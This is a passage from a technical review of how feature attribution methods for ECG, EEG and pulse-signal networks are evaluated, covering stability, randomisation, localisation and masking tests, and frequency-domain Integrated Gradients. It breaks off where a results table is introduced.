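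In one dataset, a single abnormal peak determines the class. Integrated Gradients still highlighted the peak in a network trained on random labels. That network had not learned the link between the peak and the class, but the method multiplies by the peak's height, so a tall peak gets a large score.

A low correlation also needs a control, because retraining alone changes attributions. If the attributions from two networks trained on correct labels had a correlation of 0.3, and shuffling the labels lowered it to 0.2, the shuffling would account for only a small part of the difference between attributions.

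### Stability under small changes

Two recordings that differ only by a trace of noise should usually get similar explanations. To measure this, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, compare the absolute attribution scores S for a signal y with those for a slightly noisy copy ỹ. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formula is

Stability = 1 − Σ |Sᵢ(y) − Sᵢ(ỹ)| / (Σ Sᵢ(y) + Σ Sᵢ(ỹ))

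If two attributions give scores of (0, 4, 1) and (0, 3, 2), the differences add up to 2 and all the scores to 10, so the stability is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. An attribution that gives every time step a score of 1, for every signal and every network, has a stability of 1 even though it contains no information. A single peak that moves by one time step, from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), has a stability of 0, although on an ECG both versions would mark the same heartbeat.

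Mercier and colleagues found that Dynamask, a real method, behaves much like the constant one. They measured sensitivity, for which lower values are better, on one signal from each of six datasets. Dynamask's sensitivity was 0.0000 on all six, because its training pushes every score towards its maximum or minimum. But it ranked the time steps poorly. When they started from a signal of zeros and restored the values in order of importance, Dynamask needed 55% of the handwriting data to recover 90% of the network's predictions. Ten of the other eleven methods needed between 12% and 19%.

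Low stability is also hard to interpret. If a small disturbance changes how the network responds, a faithful attribution should change too. Methods that draw random samples may also return a different map on each run, even for the same signal. GradSHAP had sensitivities between 0.66 and 1.04, compared with 0.04 to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, a closely similar method. Running GradSHAP twice on an unaltered signal would show how much of its sensitivity comes from sampling, and drawing more samples would reduce that variation.

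The 2022 benchmark was an early attempt to apply many of these tests to time series together. It covered 12 methods, with one architecture and 100 test signals per dataset. Methods that alter the input tended to be more stable, while gradient methods were faster and slightly better on infidelity, where the gap between best and worst averaged only 7.2%. Mercier and colleagues also rated continuity, the average difference between neighbouring scores, where smaller differences are better. Dynamask had the best continuity on five of the six datasets, but a constant attribution would also be perfect on this measure. No method was best on every criterion, and giving criteria such as continuity equal weight would favour uninformative maps.

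### Agreement between methods

If several methods mark the same part of a signal, it is tempting to conclude that they are right. But methods that share a flaw also agree. In a normal ECG, a small bump called the P wave comes before each main spike, and it is missing in atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Suppose that a network recognises the disorder by the missing P wave, and that the signal is exactly zero where the wave should be. Four methods with a zero baseline will all give this stretch a score of zero:

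- The gradient multiplied by the input is zero because the input is zero.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, which is also zero.
- Occlusion replaces zeros with zeros, so the output stays the same.
- Shapley values are zero because switching these inputs on or off changes nothing.

The methods agree perfectly because they share a baseline, so their agreement adds no evidence that the stretch is unimportant. Inserting a P wave there would change the prediction.

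Some methods agree because they perform nearly the same calculation, so treating their results as independent would count the same evidence twice. In the benchmark by Mercier and colleagues, Feature Ablation and Feature Permutation had identical sensitivities on all six datasets. Sarpong and Commey list other cases, such as a version of DeepLift that approaches Integrated Gradients when the input changes in small enough steps.

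Disagreement between methods is also a poor guide to whether they are correct, because methods that answer different questions can both be right. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

### Four experiments on ECG networks

*Signal or noise?*, published in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, combines comparison between methods, retraining, weight randomisation and masking. Researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. From each ten-second recording, they used the eight-lead median beat, a representative heartbeat that software computes by aligning all the beats.

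Each network had 22 convolutional layers and was trained to detect one of nine ECG classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, slow and fast versions of the normal rhythm, a delay between the upper and lower chambers (first-degree AV block), right and left bundle branch block, an unusually small main spike, and a thickened left ventricle. Training from ten random starting points per class produced 90 networks, and the mean AUROC exceeded 0.95 for every class. The 12 attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, the gradient multiplied by the input, Guided Backpropagation, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, Shapley value sampling, DeepLift, DeepLiftShap, Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, and GradSHAP.

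The first experiment compared different methods' maps for the same network and ECG. After smoothing the maps, the researchers computed the Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Correlations were low between methods that work on different principles. Among methods that use a baseline, they ranged from 0.34, for DeepLiftShap, to 0.96, between GradSHAP and the combination of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad. The 0.96 is little evidence that either method is faithful, because both average gradients over noisy signals.

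In the second experiment, the researchers applied the same method to networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, the mean correlation between maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82, and Guided GradCAM the least at 0.29. GradCAM's correlations varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. (The paper gives an overall mean of 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with class means that all lie between 0.54 and 0.62.)

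Functionally equivalent networks should get similar attributions, but equally accurate networks need not be equivalent. One may rely on the width of the main spike and another on its shape in a particular lead, in which case faithful attributions would differ. Low consistency between training runs is a problem for anyone who wants to discover new signs of a disease from one network's map, because a network from another run might give a different map. It is much weaker evidence that the map is unfaithful to its own network.

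The third experiment randomised the weights of a single atrial fibrillation network, starting at the output layer. The correlation between the new and original attribution maps fell for all 12 methods within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUROC. For most methods it ended near zero. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, it fell more slowly, and some correlation remained even when every weight was random. Plain gradients had passed this test on images, so passing on one kind of data does not guarantee passing on another.

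In the fourth experiment, a masking test, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked 1% of the values with a line between neighbouring values plus a little noise, and repeated this 30 times. Masking by SmoothGrad's ranking lowered the AUROC the most, to about 0.50. Plain gradients, DeepLiftShap and the gradient multiplied by the input lowered it to about 0.65, and most other methods to about 0.75. With GradCAM's ranking it was still 0.92.

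An attribution method can pass the weight randomisation test without identifying the inputs that matter most. GradCAM's maps stopped correlating with the originals once the weights were randomised, as they should. But the values it ranked highest had little effect on the original networks' outputs. This may be partly because its maps have low resolution, since GradCAM takes its scores from a late layer, where one position covers many time steps.

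SmoothGrad, by contrast, was the most consistent method and the best in the masking test, but part of its map did not depend on the learned weights. That part would be the same for every network, so it may account for some of the 0.82. It might also help in the masking test, because a map that only followed the steep parts of a heartbeat would still select values that most ECG networks rely on. A control that ranks the time steps by steepness alone would show how much SmoothGrad adds.

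The researchers conclude that attribution maps are exploratory tools and that users should run checks specific to their task. This is reasonable given how much the results varied, although only one of the 90 networks had its weights randomised.

### A higher score without training

An attribution can also score well on stability when the network has learned nothing, as Lam and colleagues found for EEG. Their networks clean signals rather than classify them, removing disturbances from eye movements, muscles or motion. The attribution method, SmoothGrad, estimates how much each time step affects the total energy that the network removes.

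Stability makes up a quarter of their Reliability Score. The other three parts measure whether high attribution scores coincide with the disturbance, whether the network responds to the disturbance's frequencies, and whether masking high-scoring time steps changes the removed energy more than masking random ones. As a check, they computed the score for one architecture before and after training:

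| Disturbance | Reliability, trained | Reliability, untrained | Cleaning quality, trained | Cleaning quality, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 0.5700 | 0.6354 | 0.6664 | 0.0274 |
| Muscles | 0.6912 | 0.7303 | 0.5259 | 0.0199 |
| Motion | 0.6183 | 0.6385 | 0.3754 | 0.0094 |

The untrained network had the higher Reliability Score on all three datasets, although it was useless for cleaning. Lam and colleagues respond that the score measures how well a network's behaviour is explained, regardless of whether that behaviour is good.

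This result could arise if the untrained network outputs almost nothing. It then "removes" nearly the whole signal, so the removed energy is close to the sum of the squared values, and the gradient for each value is about twice that value. The attribution is therefore highest where the signal is largest, which is often at an eye blink or a muscle twitch. Adding a little noise barely changes the attribution. Such a map would be faithful to the untrained network. This result is different from failing a weight randomisation test, which compares the maps themselves. Here only their scores are similar, and the two maps could look quite different.

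The stability part on its own also separates networks poorly. For the trained network, it was between 0.986 and 0.991 on the three datasets. Randomly shuffling the attribution scores lowered it to between 0.56 and 0.59, so a map with no meaningful order can still score 0.56. Across the nine cleaning networks, those with higher Reliability Scores tended to clean signals less well.

A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained network's score for comparison. The masking index of Šimić and colleagues did well in that comparison because it stayed close to zero for an untrained network. Classifiers may behave differently from cleaning networks, so the EEG result can't be used to predict the score of an untrained ECG classifier.

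## Scoring ECG attributions against known waveform regions

Localisation scores compare an attribution with a region marked in advance as the part of the signal that should matter. ECGs suit this test because cardiologists name the parts of a heartbeat and define many diagnoses by those parts.

### The parts of a heartbeat

A normal beat begins with the P wave, which appears as the upper chambers of the heart activate. The QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate. It is a sharp spike whose tallest point is usually the R peak. The T wave is a broader bump that appears as the lower chambers recover. Cardiologists also measure the time between the starts and ends of these waves. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, the ST segment from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave, and the QT interval from the start of the QRS complex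 to the end of the T wave.

AV block, a conduction delay between the upper and lower chambers, typically lengthens the PR interval to more than 200 milliseconds. Ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, raises or lowers the ST segment. A complete bundle branch block widens the QRS complex to more than 120 milliseconds and changes its shape.

ECGs are also attractive for this kind of testing because large public datasets are available. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database holds 48 half-hour recordings with a label for every beat. PTB-XL has 21,799 twelve-lead recordings of ten seconds each, with up to 71 different diagnostic statements. The PhysioNet 2020 collection, from a competition in automatic diagnosis, has more than 40,000 public twelve-lead recordings from several countries. These labels give the diagnosis but not the part of the waveform that justifies it. The tester has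 to mark that part, and the test result depends on how they mark it.

### Four scores for one short beat

Suppose a beat has ten time steps, with the QRS complex at steps 4 to 6. The attribution scores for the ten steps are 0, 0, 0, 3, 8, 2, 0, 6, 1 and 0.

The pointing game uses only the highest score. Here that is the 8 at step 5, which is inside the region, so the beat counts as a hit. The result for a dataset is the share of beats that are hits.

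Coverage is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the region. The three QRS steps have 13 of the 20 points, or 65%. Random scores would reach about 30%, because the region takes up three of the ten steps.

Overlap scores turn the attribution into a set of selected steps. If the tester selects as many steps as the region contains, these are steps 5, 8 and 4, two of which are in the region. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the two shared steps by the four steps that appear in at least one set, giving 0.5. The Dice score divides twice the number of shared steps by the sum of the two sets' sizes, giving 4/6, or 0.67.

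The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a cut-off. The tester goes down the ranking and, at each step in the region, records the fraction of steps so far that are in the region. The AUPRC is the mean of these fractions. The QRS steps rank first, third and fourth, so the fractions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.81. Random scores would average roughly 0.3 on a long signal with the same share of marked steps.

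Different maps do well on different scores. An attribution whose only non-zero value is at step 5 would get a hit and 100% coverage, although it misses two-thirds of the QRS complex.

### Whole beats as regions

Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of localisation and masking on ECGs in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*. They used Icentia11K, a dataset of single-lead recordings from 11,000 patients, with labels for individual beats. An 18-layer ResNet classified strips of about eight seconds as normal or as containing at least one premature beat, starting in either the upper or the lower chambers of the heart.

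Suh and colleagues marked every premature beat in a strip, from the midpoint before its R peak to the midpoint after it. They scored only strips with premature beats, because normal strips have no marked region. They also required the network to predict correctly with a probability above 90%, so that its mistakes would not count against an attribution method. This left about 3,270 strips. Their localisation score is the IoU described above, and their degradation score uses the mean of each 16-step window as the replacement value.

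| Attribution method | Localisation score | Pointing game | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.315 | 0.571 | 0.694 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| DeepLift | 0.219 | 0.590 | 0.879 |
| Plain gradients | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| KernelShap | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Localisation and masking ranked the eleven methods in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the first and last columns. (Guided Backpropagation has the same three scores as plain gradients, which suggests an error in the implementation or the table.) But the margin of the winner, Grad-CAM, differed between the two tests. It beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.002 on the degradation score, while its localisation score was more than twice as high. About 65% of the steps Grad-CAM selected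 were inside the premature beats, compared with about 37% for Integrated Gradients.

The size of the region probably explains much of that gap. Grad-CAM produces a smooth map that can fill a whole beat. A method that marks only the abnormal spike cannot score well, because the tester selects as many steps as the entire beat contains. The region can also leave out relevant signal. A beat is premature only in relation to the one before it, so a network that measures the interval between the two needs the earlier beat as well, but attribution there counts as an error in the localisation score.

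Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the most appropriate method for ECGs, but *Signal or noise?* found that Grad-CAM's ranking was the least effective in the masking test. The results may differ because the tasks differ. A coarse map can pick out one abnormal beat in an eight-second strip, but it cannot separate the parts of a single beat.

### Regions from diagnostic guidelines

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks on PTB-XL, one each for AV block, ischaemia, right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99. They then cut two beats from each recording and stretched or compressed them to 500 time steps. Two cardiologists used diagnostic guidelines to mark the boundaries of the region for each condition on this standard beat: the PR interval for AV block, the ST segment for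 ischaemia and the QRS complex for the two bundle branch blocks.

The same mask applies to all twelve leads, although the guidelines name particular leads for some conditions. An attribution therefore counts as correct if it falls in the right part of the beat, even on an uninformative lead.

Gumpfer and colleagues explained only true positives, meaning recordings with the condition that the network recognised. A wrong prediction would mix the network's error with the attribution method's, and guidelines specify where to look for evidence of a condition, not for evidence of its absence. For the second reason they also discarded negative scores. Their main measure is coverage, adjusted for chance:

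NCov = (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage) × 100

With a coverage of 63.8%, compared with 38.1% for random scores, NCov is (63.8 − 38.1)/(100 − 38.1), or 41.5%. Methods are ranked by their worst result over the four conditions, because a hospital would choose one method and apply it to whatever condition a patient has.

Three of the 13 methods use SIGN, a modification the same group had proposed earlier. SIGN multiplies by the sign of the input value (+1 or −1), where an ordinary method multiplies by the value itself. The table gives percent coverage for some of the methods. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation.

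| Attribution method | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Worst NCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 65.5 | 52.2 | 73.1 | 66.3 | 22.8 |
| Gradient × input | 56.9 | 47.7 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 15.5 |
| Random | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Plain gradients | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 | −8.6 |
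| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 | −14.6 |
| LRP | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 | −54.0 |

LRP looks nearly perfect on the bundle branch blocks, where the marked region contains the tallest part of the signal. On ischaemia, where the marked region is low and flat, it does far worse than random scores, a failure that a study of bundle branch blocks alone would have missed. Only four of the 13 methods stayed above chance on all four conditions: the three with SIGN and the gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated Gradients scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.69 with signal height, ignoring signs.

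Plain gradients and Gradient × SIGN give the same absolute scores, because multiplying by +1 or −1 does not change a score's size. Their coverage on ischaemia differs (32.8% for plain gradients, 52.2% for Gradient × SIGN) only because some scores have different signs and coverage counts only the positive ones. Ischaemia often lowers the ST segment, and a network that has learned this has a negative gradient there, because a lower value raises the predicted probability of ischaemia. Coverage leaves out that negative score under plain gradients, but Gradient × SIGN multiplies it by the negative sign of the signal, which makes it positive. Plain gradients may therefore have marked the ST segment about as strongly as Gradient × SIGN did.

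The masks are also wide. Each takes up roughly a third of the beat, based on the coverage of random scores, which spread evenly over it. A widened QRS complex of 150 milliseconds is only 15% of a one-second beat. Moving the mask edges by up to 10 of the 500 steps preserved the broad ranking. But widening the masks by 20 steps at each edge brought several of the failing methods above chance, because the ST-segment mask then included part of the QRS complex.

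Gumpfer and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of clinical plausibility and do not claim that it shows faithfulness. They ran no masking or randomisation tests, partly because masked ECGs no longer resemble real ones. They also point out that a method could get high coverage by marking a region the network does not use.

### A coloured QT interval

Localisation scores can also rise because the input has changed. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two identical image networks to recognise a dangerously long QT interval from pictures of single beats. One network received plain black traces, and the other received the same traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart. The training data came from 22 healthy volunteers in a drug trial, and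 the test data came from people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

On the first-visit recordings, the AUROC was 0.903 with colour and 0.719 without. The researchers compared eight attribution methods on 125 at-risk beats from 17 participants. Localisation in the QT region improved with colour for seven of them. For Integrated Gradients, for example, it rose from 0.692 to 0.801. Stability improved for nearly all the methods. But the mask only approximates the QT interval, and Hutchinson and colleagues advise reading the results as agreement with the general structure of the waveform. Colour also fills almost the same area as the mask, so a method that responds to any visible content would score better with colour whatever the network had learned.

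They measured faithfulness separately, by masking the regions with high scores and recording the fall in predicted risk. For occlusion, the median was 0.818 with colour and −0.630 without, mostly because the network with colour detected far more of the at-risk beats (85 compared with 23). On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the faithfulness advantage of colour disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. The network with colour still had better localisation scores on these beats for six of the seven methods compared, so the localisation scores did not track this measure of faithfulness.

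The same separation is clearer in two methods. On the plain traces, LRP had a localisation score of 0.825, among the highest, but a small disturbance of the input changed its maps almost completely (stability 0.008). Grad-CAM's localisation score was about 0.69 with colour, but masking the regions it highlighted had almost no effect.

### Twenty recordings marked by experts

Experts can also mark each recording individually, which allows for differences between patients but takes much more work. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026), two experts diagnosed 20 PTB-XL recordings and marked the segments that mattered, without seeing the original diagnosis or the network's prediction.

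CineECG reconstructs the path of the electrical impulse through a three-dimensional model of the heart. Dobiczek and colleagues added up a twelve-lead network's attributions at each time step and coloured the path with the totals. These agreed with the experts' markings for CineECG with a Dice score of 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the original attributions and the markings for the ordinary ECG. They conclude that the projection filters out noise and improves localisation.

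The gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers chose the attribution method, its processing and the cut-off between high and low scores to maximise the Dice score on the same 20 recordings. The experts also marked the two displays separately, so the two figures were measured against different targets.

A simple control would help, because selecting every time step can produce a respectable Dice score. If experts mark a share m of the steps, that score is 2m/(1 + m), or 0.56 when m is 39%. KernelShap and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one signal, had rank correlations of about zero with the experts' markings, yet their Dice scores were 0.46 on CineECG and 0.42 on the ordinary ECG. An uninformative map would probably score about the same after its cut-off was optimised. The best results are higher than these scores by 0.10 on CineECG and 0.05 on the ordinary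 ECG.

The attribution maps agreed with the experts more when the network's diagnosis differed from theirs (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the attribution highlights the abnormality even when the network's final layer misclassifies it. But a map that matches the experts on a misclassified recording may explain the prediction poorly, although 20 cases are too few to tell.

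### How the QRS complex became "ground truth"

Some papers that propose new attribution methods treat an expected region as the correct attribution. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of TimeX++, which trains a separate network to select a small part of the signal that preserves the prediction. They explain that the truly important features are known for their synthetic datasets, and then apply the same measures to real ECGs. When the network being explained was a Transformer, the AUPRC on the ECGs was 0.660 for TimeX++, 0.472 for its predecessor TimeX and 0.418 for Integrated Gradients.

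Zheng, Liu and colleagues took their dataset settings, including the reference for the ECGs, from TimeX. The original *TimeX++* (2024) defines the ground truth as the QRS interval, "where arrhythmias can be detected", and credits a 2023 paper, most likely the one that introduced TimeX. The mask therefore rests on a medical claim about where a disorder is visible, not on a study of what the networks use. That claim is also too broad, since atrial fibrillation shows in missing P waves and an irregular rhythm. Although the 2026 paper uses this mask as its reference, it cites *When comparing to ground truth is wrong*, by Faber and colleagues, to support the principle that an explanation should account for the network's output and not the true label.

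One experiment in the same paper shows how little this score can depend on the network. TimeX++ learns by minimising several losses. In the published objective, the network being explained enters only one of them, which compares its prediction for the original signal with its prediction for the altered one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues removed each loss in turn. These are the AUPRC values for the full method and for the version without that comparison:

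| Version of TimeX++ | FreqShapes (planted features) | SeqComb-MV (planted features) | ECG (QRS complex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Without the network's predictions | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |

Without the network's predictions, TimeX++ collapsed on the synthetic data but lost only 0.039 on the ECGs, where it still scored far above TimeX and Integrated Gradients. An explainer that never used the network would therefore have beaten every competing method in the comparison. The QRS complex stands out from the rest of the beat, which is probably enough for the explainer to locate it using the other losses. TimeX++ also scored almost the same for three kinds of network, between 0.651 and 0.673. All three may rely on the QRS complex, but an attribution that depends little on the network would produce the same result.

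The paper's third measure, the area under the recall curve, has the simpler flaw of giving a perfect score to an attribution of 1 at every step. Recall at a cut-off τ is the share of marked steps with scores of at least τ, so averaging it over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives the mean score inside the region. In the ECG experiments that removed losses, the version with the highest value, 0.631, had an AUPRC that had fallen to 0.152.

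### A correct diagnosis from another region

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a network which gives the right diagnosis uses the region a cardiologist would, and this may be false. Suppose an ischaemia network relies on the T wave, which ischaemia can also alter. A faithful attribution that assigns 90% of its total to the T wave would have at most 10% coverage of the ST segment. An attribution that highlights the ST segment for every network would score far higher, even though it would be wrong about this network. Scoring only true positives does not help, because the network can reach the right diagnosis from the T wave.

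Some evidence suggests that ECG networks use unexpected information. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023), an ECG classifier appeared to rely mainly on the mean of the signal for 44.3% of the test samples. The attribution map over time for one normal beat suggested a focus on the QRS complex, and the reliance on the mean became visible only when the researchers converted the attributions from time steps to frequencies. This evidence is not independent, because it comes from an attribution method. But a mask over part of a beat cannot represent the mean, which is a property of the whole signal.

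Gumpfer and colleagues reply that they applied every attribution method to the same network. On the same recordings, LRP with SIGN placed 63.8% of its attribution in the ischaemia region and LRP placed 4.6%, so the network cannot explain the difference. They infer that the ranking of methods is informative even if the absolute coverage is not.

The first part of this reply is sound, since a difference between two maps of one network must come from the methods. But more coverage means a better map only if the network relies on the marked region, which is the assumption in dispute. If the network takes only a tenth of its evidence from the ST segment, 4.6% is closer to the truth than 63.8%. Earlier work by the same group found that attributions concentrated on the leads that guidelines recommend, but that finding also depends on attributions.

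Both maps could be correct. For example, suppose a network's output is five times the ST level plus the height of the R peak, and a patient has an ST level of 0.2 and an R peak of 2. Multiplying the gradient by the input assigns 1 to the ST segment and 2 to the R peak, so the ST segment's coverage is 33%. Gradient × SIGN assigns them 5 and 1, for a coverage of 83%. If a healthy beat has the same R peak and an ST level of 0, the contributions relative to that beat are 1 and 0, and the coverage is 100%. Only the comparison changes between these calculations, not the network. A cardiologist who asks how this patient differs from a healthy one needs the last calculation, but the first may still describe the network correctly.

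Comparing the four conditions gives a somewhat stronger argument. The methods that multiply by the input produced similar maps for all four networks, with high scores around the R peak, while the maps from the SIGN methods changed with the diagnosis. Four networks trained for different diagnoses could all depend on the R peak, but it is more likely that the similar maps mostly follow the height of the signal. This is a reason to distrust those maps, whether or not the networks use the guideline regions.

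Marked regions can also be useful when the tester hasn't decided in advance which one matters. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats intervals such as the P wave and the QRS complex as the units of explanation and gives each its own score. A tester could then alter one interval at a time and check whether the network's output changes as the scores predict.

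## Masking tests on heart, brain and pulse signals

Masking tests rely on the assumption that overwriting part of a signal removes the evidence in that part. But in heart, brain and pulse signals, the same evidence often remains elsewhere in the recording, or the overwritten part becomes evidence of something new.

### Evidence that repeats with every beat

Suppose a network's probability of bundle branch block is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of abnormal beats in the recording. With ten abnormal beats, the probability is 0.999. Masking one beat lowers it to 0.998, masking five lowers it to 0.969, and masking nine still leaves it at 0.5. So a correct attribution gets a nearly flat masking curve, as in the earlier example of a network that takes the larger of two inputs.

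One remedy is to mask the same part of every beat at once. Overwriting all ten QRS complexes reduces the probability to 0 in one step, and comparing this with the effect of overwriting all ten T waves shows which wave the network depends on. But this test no longer checks whether the attribution ranks the ten beats correctly.

Masking works much better for a recording with a single premature beat, because the evidence appears only once. The same attribution method can therefore score well on premature beats and badly on bundle branch block, even if it is equally faithful on both.

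### Evidence in the time between beats

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model-based system that labels every beat in a ten-second ECG. One example comes from recording 100 of the MIT-BIH database, where the beats are about 0.8 seconds apart. One beat comes 0.656 seconds after the previous one, and the next comes 0.994 seconds later. The early beat has a narrow QRS complex and is about as tall as its neighbours. Much of the evidence that it is premature therefore lies in its timing, which no single time step contains.

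Masking cannot remove this evidence without creating another irregularity. Overwriting the flat line between the beats leaves the intervals unchanged, while overwriting the early beat leaves a 1.65-second gap that looks like a missed beat. A better test would move the early beat 0.169 seconds later, making both intervals 0.825 seconds. If the label then changes to normal, the network probably relied on the timing; otherwise, it may have relied on the beat's shape, including its P wave, which moves with it.

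Li and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on attribution. They picked out 867 abnormal beats that came first or last in their ten-second window, where the window's edge cuts off the interval on one side. The system labelled 60.6% of them correctly. When they centred the window on each of the same beats, accuracy rose to 69.4%. Centring the window also adds neighbouring beats for comparison, so the gain does not come from the intervals alone. But it shows that an attribution confined to the beat would leave out part of what the system uses.

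### Leads that can be computed from other leads

Leads I, II and III of the twelve-lead ECG measure voltages between the arms and the left leg, and lead III always equals lead II minus lead I. Three further leads are also combinations of I and II, so these six limb leads contain only two independent signals. Masking lead III therefore removes no information, because a network could recompute it from leads I and II. A particular network may not do so, however. If its output falls when lead III is masked, this shows that the network relies on the lead, not that the lead contains unique information.

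Masking one limb lead also creates a combination of values that no correct recording could contain. If lead I is 0.5 millivolts and lead II is 1.2, lead III must be 0.7. Setting lead III to zero breaks this relation, and the network's output may change for that reason. The tester can avoid this by altering leads I and II and recomputing the other four limb leads. The six chest leads are not exactly related in this way, but their signals overlap heavily.

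EEG channels can overlap in the same way. In one of the datasets in *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026), many channels are voltage differences between neighbouring electrodes. On the right side of the head, two chains of four such channels run from the same front electrode to the same back electrode. Both chains add up to the same total difference, so any one of the eight channels can be calculated from the other seven.

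### Flat lines that have a meaning

Drawing a straight line through the P wave of a normal beat removes the wave, and a missing P wave is a sign of atrial fibrillation. Flattening one QRS complex in a regular rhythm produces a pause, and flattening a whole lead mimics a loose electrode. In all three cases, the model's output may change because of what the tester added.

*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) replaces removed parts of wristband data with the mean of the training signals rather than zeros. The heart-rate signal is in beats per minute, so zeros would mean a pulse of zero, while the mean keeps the heart rate plausible.

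Masking with the mean training signal works for slowly changing signals such as heart rate or skin temperature, but not for raw ECGs or pulse waves. Those recordings start at different points in the cycle, so the peaks of some cancel the troughs of others, and their mean is close to a flat line. The average of N sine waves with random starting points typically has 1/√N times the original amplitude, or 1% for 10,000 recordings.

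### Why time-step scores miss a frequency

Evidence can also lie in how fast a signal oscillates. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a small network by hand so that its workings are fully known. It separates waves of around 1 Hz (one cycle per second) from waves of around 4 Hz. One channel passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz, and the other passes only those above. Each channel then sets negative values to zero and averages the result. For a wave of amplitude a that the filter scales by b, this average is ab/π.

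Integrated Gradients is unhelpful here, even though its scores add up to the right total. With a zero baseline, an ideal filter and a 4 Hz wave, the score of a time step is |x|/(2N), where x is its value and N is the number of time steps. Scores are therefore high at the peaks and troughs and zero where the wave crosses zero. A 5 Hz wave would produce the same pattern with the peaks closer together, so a reader would have to count the peaks to learn what the network responds to.

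Masking time steps has a related weakness. Overwriting a few peaks leaves the frequency easy to measure from the rest of the wave.

### Integrated Gradients over frequencies and sources

Kechris and colleagues compute attributions in another domain without retraining the network. A transform T turns the signal x into components z, such as frequencies, and its inverse T⁻¹ turns them back into the signal. Placing the inverse in front of the network f gives a function g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)) that takes components as input. They then apply Integrated Gradients to g as before, along a straight line from the transformed baseline ẑ to z.

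The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, needs one more step because its components are complex numbers. Each has a real part p and an imaginary part q, which together give the amplitude and timing of one frequency. Kechris and colleagues treat the two parts as separate inputs and add their scores:

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) ∂g/∂pᵢ + (qᵢ − q̂ᵢ) ∂g/∂qᵢ ] dα

The scores still sum to f(x) − f(x̂). In the hand-built network, the entire ab/π goes to the one frequency that is present.

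For a linear transform such as the Fourier transform, the straight path from baseline to signal is the same in both domains, so the network processes the same intermediate signals. The total attribution is also the same, but it is divided among the transform's components instead of among time points. The method therefore has the same baseline problem as Integrated Gradients, and Kechris and colleagues used only a zero baseline.

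They applied it to a network that estimates heart rate from a wristband's optical sensor, which measures the pulse from changes in reflected light. A clean pulse signal consists mainly of one wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that rate. Arm movements add other waves. Since each sensor reading is the sum of pulse and movement, the score for a time step doesn't show which of the two the network used. In one example with an error of 0.93 beats per minute, the frequency scores were high at the heart rate and twice that rate. In another, with an error of 26.78, they were high at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

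For seizure detection from EEG, Kechris and colleagues scored sources found by independent component analysis instead of frequencies. Each electrode records a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. The analysis models the recordings as X = AS, where S contains statistically independent sources and A is the mixing matrix, and estimates the inverse of A to recover the sources. In their main example, the highest-scoring source contained most of the seizure activity, a repeating spike-and-wave pattern at about 4.5 Hz. Sources dominated by muscle activity scored close to zero.

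### Deleting frequencies and sources

Kechris and colleagues tested the heart-rate attributions by deleting the highest-scoring frequencies or time steps and measuring how much the heart-rate estimate changed. They then repeated the test, keeping only the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the average change in beats per minute across 15 people.

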